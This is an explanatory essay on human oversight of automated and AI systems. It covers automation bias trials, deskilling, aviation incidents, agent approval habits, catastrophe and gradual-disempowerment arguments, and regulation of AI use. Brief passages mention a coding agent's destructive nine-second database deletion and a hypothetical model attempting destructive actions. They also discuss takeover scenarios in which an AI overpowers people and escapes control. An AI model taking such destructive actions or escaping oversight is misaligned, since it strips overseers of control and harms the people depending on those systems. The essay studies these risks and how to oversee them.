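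People find it hard to keep watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its rare double jumps. After about half an hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible", but this goes further than Mackworth's results, because his subjects still caught most of the jumps. An alarm can be used to detect faults instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

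Staff at the electricity company who spent years writing schedules by hand may notice when one looks wrong, but successors who have only ever approved schedules probably won't. Bainbridge reported a similar concern about the automated plants of her time, whose operators had learned their skills before automation. She also suggested that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training.

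Losing the easy work can also make a job more stressful. At the National Academies workshop, Cristina Banks described a call centre that automated its simple calls. Staff then took difficult calls one after another, and their stress and anxiety rose.

*Aircraft automation and human performance* (Hörhager, 2025), a study of 496 incidents from a NASA database, reports that pilots mostly like automation and that accident rates have fallen. But Hörhager also concludes that in critical situations automation can add to pilots' workload and make them less aware of what is happening.

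### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, or to miss what the automation failed to flag. Experiments in radiology have tested both, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews these experiments and their limits.

Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

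| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the other experiment, which tested the effect of missing warnings, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

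Neither figure applies directly to a clinic. Real systems err far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's health depended on the answers. But the bias could be worse when errors are rare, because people have less reason to stay alert. At the National Academies workshop, Harvard professor David Bates worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate.

Doctors who know about AI's faults can still follow its bad advice. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors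 in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

The doctors who received some faulty recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound recommendations, the first group got about 62% of the cases with faulty recommendations right. So they avoided many of the errors, though some may not have looked at the recommendation. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

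The problem may not be specific to machines. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

The choice of participants also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon's online gig workers, who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. Studies that gave experts a task from their own job found much weaker bias or none. The Pakistani trial suggests that experts are still vulnerable to automation bias, although its doctors were not treating real patients.

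### Where people and AI worked well together

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, a model scored each scan, and radiologists read most scans once and the riskiest twice. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading with AI. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would have risen if radiologists were missing more. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so there was no sign of harm.

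The radiologists in that trial had a narrow task and could check a marked spot by looking at it. Diagnosis from a written case is more open-ended, and the results are mixed. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a later trial of 58 doctors trained to use AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without. The model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

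In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the AI is now better more often.

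Human reviewers can lower a system's average accuracy and still be worth having, because some errors cost far more than others. Suppose the electricity company's optimiser produces 1,000 schedules, of which 20 are unsafe. Staff catch and fix 12 of the 20 but needlessly change 49 of the 980 good ones, so the number of good schedules falls from 980 to 943. If a needless change wastes £2,000 and an unsafe schedule costs £500,000, the staff waste £98,000 and save £6 million.

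*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of AI diagnosis have used written cases. One trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot, so widespread copying is unlikely. But this doesn't show that the doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because doctors who ignored it would have written similar notes.

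### Does skill fade when AI helps every day?

Skill loss, which doctors call deskilling, is a decline in what people can do without automation. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for it at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot growths in the bowel. After that, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could examine the same doctors' work on days without it.

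In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, and AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could be partly chance. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it months earlier.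 Dependence on the AI, haste or a different mix of patients could each explain that.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a different measure from the one used in Poland.

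| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on alternate dates | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out skill loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they had little reason to rely on it.

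Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain the difference, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. This matters when people are the fallback, because an operator who has stopped paying attention may recover quickly, while one who has forgotten how to write a schedule needs retraining.

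A three-year study of 53 doctors at a Japanese hospital also found no decline. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving on colonoscopies without AI, and those with low rates stayed about the same, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

### Eighteen aviation incidents and accidents

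Most of these medical experiments tested one person with one tool, while airline pilots supervise many automated systems at once. In 2025 Michael Rayo and his colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents, tracing how the automation's behaviour helped or hindered the crew. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, lists their findings, including these:

- Automated systems can counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a problem, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.
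- One system can hide another's fault by compensating for it, until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder to recover from. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way.
- Safeguards against faulty automation can fail too. A missing alert delays the crew's diagnosis, and a false one can prompt the wrong action.
- Crews can't always tell which system controls what, because the automation may change its settings without making this clear.
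- Faults can speed events up, or appear in a busy phase of flight when there is little time to diagnose them.

Even an attentive crew would be unable to overcome many of these problems, so telling pilots to concentrate harder would not solve them. Rayo and his colleagues also found that crews are central to resolving automation faults, mainly by changing which systems are on and how they are set. Their 18 cases can't show how often crews succeed, because investigators seldom examine faults that pilots fix quickly.

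### How people supervise AI agents

People who use AI agents often have to approve each action. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't show that users were careless. A better measure of their oversight would be the share of harmful requests that they approved.

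Many users of AI agents stop approving actions one by one. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users let its agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to supervising the agent. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but supervision doesn't help when a mistake happens as fast as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which took nine seconds. These figures come from the company that sells the agent and cover mostly programming, where people can undo many errors.

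Frequent requests can also turn approval into a habit. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. It often stopped with an unclear error message. Operators got used to pressing P to continue, dozens or even hundreds of times a day, and did the same when the machine really malfunctioned. There were six overdose accidents, and three patients died.

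### Blaming the nearest human

A person who approves an action is easy to blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Likewise, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so shield the technology and its maker, even if that person had little control. Elish used Air France 447 as an example, because many accounts of the crash blamed the pilots and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their task.

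The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car partly fits the idea. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly predict her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

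But Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and federal investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to prevent complacency. The company had recently gone from two operators per car to one. Vasquez shared the blame, but only she faced criminal charges.

### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 oversight policies and found that most assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, though the evidence suggests they often can't. The requirement then gives false reassurance, which helps agencies justify flawed systems and shifts the blame to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, then get public approval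 before using it.

Some of Green's evidence comes from his own experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one from 2019, in which he and Yiling Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. But the participants were online workers, the kind of people who seem most prone to automation bias. The MASAI trial also shows that people can work well with AI when the task suits them.

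A common reply to Green is that poor oversight calls for better design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks at how to design both the overseer's screen and the job itself. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, which is close to Green's demand for evidence. The main disagreement is over what to do before that evidence exists. Green would keep the system out of use until then.

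Past attempts at better design give some reason for caution. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that, nearly 30 years after Bainbridge's paper, technology had become faster and more reliable but her ironies remained. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the usual remedies, such as training, procedures and more automation, can add to the problem. The dispute matters in practice because the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems (a later section covers the rules).

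### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or practise on a simulator. In 2014 Stephen Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument, so practice probably needs to include diagnosis. The electricity company's monthly day of manual planning would be more useful if somebody hid a fault in the data for staff to find.

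Making checking easier also seems to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort, so overruling a system should be as quick as approving its output. False alarms waste effort too. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning model, used in hundreds of US hospitals, that missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test. About 88% of its alerts were false, so a nurse would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. But Mackworth's experiments suggest that having too little to do is also a problem.

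Designers often try to help by having AI explain its advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, these explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers. Warnings about particular cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which combined ratings from three other kinds of model. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

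The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. It also used planted errors, so it doesn't show what happens when all the models share a mistake and the light is green. Information that doesn't come from a model avoids the problem of shared mistakes. Bainbridge favoured a suggestion to wire the most important displays directly to the plant's instruments. The electricity company could show its staff the metered demand and the actual reserve next to the forecast.

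People can also form their own view before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and her colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. But participants rated the most effective designs worst, so a company might struggle to keep its staff using them.

Researchers have rarely tested the effect of giving staff real authority to refuse a system's recommendations. Even staff who have that authority on paper can face poor incentives. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for following an AI's wrong advice or for rejecting its correct advice. Tired staff will probably approve a recommendation if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation.

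A company can at least measure whether its overseers catch errors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert images of fake weapons into pictures of real bags, then display a message saying it was a test. The electricity company could insert one unsafe schedule a month, provided the software blocked it from reaching the power stations. After two years it would have 24 results, enough to distinguish staff who catch nine in ten from staff who catch half. Bainbridge warned that people stop trusting automation if its designers make it fail more often on purpose, so staff would need to know about the tests. Managers would also see how they respond when an operator rejects a schedule at six in the evening.

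## Whether such failures could add up to a catastrophe

The failures described so far ruined some people's lives, but the societies around them kept working. Australia had electricity, food and elections throughout Robodebt. Some researchers think that failures in systems that depend on AI could one day combine into a catastrophe, meaning deaths on a vast scale or a permanent loss of human control over society. The argument for a sudden catastrophe has four premises:

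1. AI comes to run many essential functions, such as electricity, payments, food distribution and health care.
2. A failure can spread from one sector to others, or strike several at once.
3. People cannot step in before the damage becomes severe.
4. People cannot restore services before vast numbers die or the loss of control becomes permanent.

All four conditions have to hold in the same crisis, so one good fallback could reduce a catastrophe to a severe but temporary crisis. None of them requires an AI that wants to harm anyone. Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues for a different scenario, in which developers build AI that can overpower humanity, fail to give it the goals they intended, and lose control of it. The electricity company's forecaster could contribute to a catastrophe that meets the four conditions even if it has no goals.

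### Will AI run essential functions?

AI mostly doesn't run critical systems on its own yet, so the premise that it will is a forecast. Very few British financial firms let AI agents act largely on their own, and people still run North American grid control rooms.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to expect AI to replace people at work. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also follow wage, safety and tax rules for people that have few equivalents for AI. And once people expect AI to take over a task, they stop learning to do it, so employers have fewer people they could hire instead.

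However, adoption is slow where safety is at stake, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. It is also uneven. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that AI is spreading at different speeds in the EU, China and the United States because their laws and institutions are very different. Countries are therefore less likely to all hand over the same functions to AI in the same decade.

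Slow adoption gives people more time to prepare, but the premise could still come true in 20 years. Failures of AI that runs only electricity and communications might be enough to cause a catastrophe, because nearly every other service depends on those two.

### Could a failure cross sectors and borders?

Failures already spread from one sector to another. In 2010 the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and his colleagues showed mathematically that two networks that depend on each other can collapse after damage that either could have survived alone. For example, power stations may need a communications network to control them, while that network needs their electricity. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that this is a result about a model, and that applying it to a real country requires evidence about which of its systems depend on each other.

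Real countries have many barriers to such a collapse. Hospitals have generators, shops can take cash, and neighbouring grids run different equipment under different rules. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed in April 2025, automatic protection cut the lines to France, where only a small area briefly lost power. Local differences in equipment also help, since a bug in one make of router can't crash another make.

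These barriers are weaker against a common-cause failure. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit airlines, hospitals and banks on several continents within hours, though it crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers. The Iberian blackout was more severe where it struck, but it was confined to one region. No technical failure has yet been both that severe and worldwide, so there is good support for this premise at the scale of a region but very little at the scale of the world.

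### Could people step in and restore services?

People often fail to step in within minutes, as happened at Knight Capital and PocketOS. A catastrophe, however, would require them to keep failing for days or weeks, in many places at once. With more time, they can act even before they understand the fault, as the FAA did with its ground stop. The evidence on human oversight mostly concerns people who have to catch a single error quickly, so we can infer little from it about what thousands of engineers could do in a week.

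The best evidence against the argument that such failures could add up to a catastrophe is how quickly operators have recovered from past ones. Spain's grid operator and Amazon both restored their services in less than a day. A blackout could kill vast numbers of people only if it outlasted the fuel in hospital generators, the water in the mains and the food in the shops, over an area too large for outsiders to supply.

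Several things could make an outage last that long. A failure could damage equipment as well as software, and a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. The systems engineers need for the restart might also be down. Or too few people might still know how to do the work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that organisations that replace junior staff with AI save money now but stop producing the experts who would maintain their systems later. The paper's evidence comes mainly from software development, so it is only a guess that the same will happen with grid engineers.

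### What smaller failures can teach

Societies also learn to manage hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and procedures for doing so, and AI's users could do the same. On this view, regular embarrassing outages could help protect against a catastrophe, because people can learn from each one what to fix.

If 100 large outages have all ended in recovery, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such outages end without recovery. But even a 3% chance per outage would be a considerable risk if there are several large outages a year. And this rough estimate applies only to outages like those in the record. In nearly all of them, most of the world was still working and could send engineers, fuel and spare parts. A failure that struck several regions together would remove that help, so we can learn little about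 it from a long run of ordinary recoveries.

Learning also requires somebody to see the harm. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that harm from AI is often delayed or moves to places where nobody is monitoring it. A company can then comply with more and more rules while the harm continues elsewhere. Paz argues from complex systems theory and doesn't measure how often this happens.

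The point about unfamiliar failures applies to both sides of the debate. If it is right, ordinary outages can't show whether a worldwide failure is likely or survivable.

### Harm that accumulates

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two routes to extinction or permanent collapse. On the "decisive" route, a single abrupt event is the cause, typically a takeover by a superintelligent AI. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative route to climate change, in which no single emission matters much.

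Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake material has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and household devices give criminals a way into the networks that run essential services. Governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Nobody trusts official announcements, so governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The sudden blackout leads to catastrophe only because these problems had built up over the previous 15 years.

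Harm accumulates if it happens faster than people repair it. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses five a year to disruptions, and regains four through repairs. After 30 years it has 70 points left. If repairs restore five a year, no harm accumulates. There is no agreed way to measure resilience, and Kasirzadeh leaves it to later work to determine where the dangerous thresholds lie, so we can't use her account to judge how close any country is to one.

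Jedlička objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes things worse, when people also resist. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of rising risk includes partial recoveries, but she does give organised opposition little role. Jedlička thinks resistance also carries risk, because a conflict between people who live off AI and people who have lost their work to it could itself be the worst disruption, and could begin before very advanced AI arrives.

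Kasirzadeh answers two further objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed. But COVID-19 is mainly evidence that trouble spreads. Power, food supplies and governments kept working in most countries, which is evidence that societies can recover. The second objection is that accumulation is too complex to predict, and she replies that this is a reason to monitor it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reaches a similar practical conclusion. Because this route to catastrophe has no single cause or defining event, much of the effort to manage it has to happen where AI enters society, including making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

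### Losing control without a breakdown

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. If AI removes that need, each could keep working while serving people less and less, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

The argument starts with the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI does the work, that money no longer goes to workers, and over time production shifts away from what people want.

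Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. Ideas that AI systems write, select and pass on would not have that limit. A small early example is "Sydney", an unstable personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, companies trained later models on what they wrote, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

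States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments that depend on oil revenue are often less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that depend on taxes from AI companies. Police and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, but an automated force might not refuse.

Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. People can still buy what they need, but they now rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on their taxes. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are rich but have little influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

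One objection is that people will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, as the legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues. Norway supports this view, since it remains a healthy democracy despite its enormous oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its workers. Another objection is that if every AI system did what its user wanted, people could ask their systems where society was heading and agree to change course. Asking would help them see the problem, but a company that foresaw the outcome might still be unable to afford to stop first.

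Other critics dispute what the outcome would be, or whether it would be bad. A reader of *Gradual disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong thought power was more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI systems that had gone wrong, than to slip gradually away from everyone. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post about the paper, noted that Europe's aristocrats lost influence peacefully during industrialisation and that few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history to make a different point, that English landowners lost power even though they began with most of the wealth.

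There is little direct evidence either way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in people's real conversations with AI, such as a distorted picture of reality. It treats this as distinct from the permanent, structural loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so its findings can't confirm or refute their argument. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

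### From a large disruption to extinction

Even a worldwide breakdown would leave most of the distance to extinction uncovered. In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that people often run together, and ask what an argument for each would have to show:

| Outcome | What must still hold after a huge disruption |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Something kills every survivor, including people in remote places who depend little on modern infrastructure |
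| Irreversible collapse | Survivors can never rebuild, even in a different form |
| Permanent disempowerment | People lose their influence over society and every realistic way of getting it back |

It is hard to establish that such failures could cause human extinction. Even a disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people. Losing electricity, payments and hospitals could kill a huge number of people, but it's not obvious how it would kill people in a fishing village that never had much of these services. A permanent collapse is just as hard to establish. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years may recover after 100, so anyone who claims a collapse would be irreversible needs to explain why recovery would stay impossible.

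Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, held a similar view of extinction. He wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war worried him more than AI did. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, he and his colleagues found that AI could conceivably cause extinction, but that doing so would be extremely difficult. They considered a pandemic a more plausible way for AI to do it than nuclear war or climate change.

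Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could take as long as it needed to kill everyone who remained. This is a serious reply if the AI has goals and pursues them, as in Dung's argument. It doesn't apply to a breakdown, because a failed power grid has no goal of killing the survivors. Of the three outcomes, permanent disempowerment is the one that failures and dependence could most plausibly produce without such an AI, because it doesn't require anyone to die.

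### Why there is no credible overall probability

Sienicki and Sienicki show how the pieces of an estimate would fit together:

total risk = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given a catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

The last term covers gradual disempowerment, which an estimate based only on disasters would miss. They put no numbers into the formula, and the four premises suggest why. Here are two invented analysts, each judging every premise on the assumption that the ones above it hold:

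| Premise | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs many essential functions | 90% | 50% |
| A failure spreads across them worldwide | 50% | 10% |
| People can't step in in time | 50% | 10% |
| People can't restore services in time | 30% | 1% |
| All four | about 1 in 15 | 1 in 20,000 |

Present evidence doesn't rule out either set of judgements, yet their results differ by a factor of more than 1,000. An average of the two results would have no better basis. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, collects experts' estimates where they exist, but experts have no record of such events to check their estimates against. Kasirzadeh makes the same point about numerical estimates of unprecedented risks.

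Parts of the argument can be measured. Regulators can count the functions that AI runs without approval, and researchers can test how often different models make the same mistake. A water company can switch off its control software for an afternoon, under supervision, and see whether its staff cope. Official statistics already include labour's share of national income. The other parts depend on scenarios: whether a failure could be both severe and worldwide, how much strain a society can take before it stops recovering, and whether people who had lost control could ever regain it.

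## The case for regulating deployment rather than development

A law meant to prevent such failures has to say who must do what, and when. An AI model passes through several stages between the developer's computers and a control room, and lawmakers can attach duties to any of them. For the electricity company's forecaster, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who is in control | Example of a duty |
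|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer builds the forecaster from weather records and past demand | Developer | Protect the model from thieves |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff use the forecaster in their work | Developer | Limit which systems it can reach |
| Release | The developer offers it to electricity companies | Developer | Disclose known faults |
| Integration | The electricity company connects it to the optimiser | Deployer | Test the two together |
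| Operation | The control room relies on it every day | Deployer | Keep enough reserve and a fallback |

"Deployment" can mean either a developer's release of a model or an organisation's use of it. "Pre-deployment testing" usually means testing before release, but a hospital that "deploys" a model is using it. If 500 organisations use one model, a rule that applies "at deployment" could bind the developer once or each of the 500 organisations separately. Here, "release" means the developer's act, "use" means integration and operation, and "deployment regulation" means rules on use.

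The argument for it has four premises:

1. The risk from an AI model depends on the setting in which people use it.
2. The deployer can observe that setting and change it.
3. Regulators of each sector, such as energy or health, already know the setting.
4. Duties on use can take effect before harm becomes irreversible.

If these claims hold, lawmakers should put the main duties on the organisations that use AI. The argument's best-known supporters don't go so far as to say that developers need no duties at all.

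### How much depends on the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use the example of phishing. A phishing email might tell the recipient to click on a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is therefore to stop it from writing emails at all. They prefer defences that work where the attack arrives, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

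Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents. But accidents can also depend on the setting. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests and far worse in hospitals. The electricity company had a blackout because managers had cut the reserve, not because the forecaster had become less accurate.

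California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system was used in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. These objections are reasons not to select models by size, but they don't show that developers should have no duties. Newsom wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and a year later he signed a different law that binds large developers.

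One objection to the premise is that a model's dangerous capabilities don't depend on where it is used. A model that can break into computers has that ability whether a hospital uses it to write letters or a criminal uses it to steal, and the hospital can control only its own use. The model's tendencies also matter, because Anthropic's models behaved differently in the 2026 tests after getting through the same kind of opening. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, reasonably argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it.

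Suppose a model attempts something destructive in one of every 10,000 tasks, and one attempt in ten causes damage. Over a million tasks, it would make 100 attempts and cause damage ten times. Halving either rate would halve the damage. A developer that makes attempts rarer protects every deployer at once, while a deployer protects only itself but can often reduce its own risk much further, for instance by delaying every deletion for 48 hours. The premise is therefore true of part of the risk, and the size of that part depends on the kind of harm.

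### What deployers can see and change

Only the electricity company knows how much reserve it holds, who is on shift, and whether the optimiser is giving advice or acting on its own. The company switched the optimiser from advising to acting by changing one setting, without retraining it, so a rule on training would not have applied.

The company knows much less about the forecaster itself. It can't inspect the training data or work out from the parameters when a forecast will jump, and the developer may control the updates. If the company needs six weeks to test a new version and the developer replaces the model every month, the company will never finish testing one version before the next arrives.

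A large bank might negotiate with an AI developer for advance notice of updates, but a rural clinic probably couldn't. A law could require developers to give notice, disclose known faults and keep old versions available for a time. Without such duties on developers, deployers may be unable to meet their own.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) that rules on use can also burden the economy as much as rules on models, and often much more. Every organisation that uses AI has to comply, so some may decide not to adopt it. Developers then lose customers, so rules on use may not leave developers as free to experiment as supporters hope.

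### What sector regulators know

An energy regulator employs people who understand what a 60 MW reserve means, and it can already inspect power companies and punish them for avoidable blackouts. A new regulator for all AI would have to learn about grids, hospitals and aircraft at the same time.

Regulators' experience in a sector doesn't guarantee that they know enough, though, as the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX showed. Most financial authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in 2025.

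Links between sectors are even harder to regulate, because each regulator may check only its own sector. For example, an electricity company might need ten hours to restart its grid and rely on the mobile phone network to direct its crews. The energy regulator checks that the crews have phones, and the telecoms regulator checks that the phone masts have four hours of battery power. Both approve the arrangements, but in a blackout the phones stop working six hours before the power is due to return. Ten sectors form 45 pairs, and no sector regulator is responsible for checking how two sectors might fail together.

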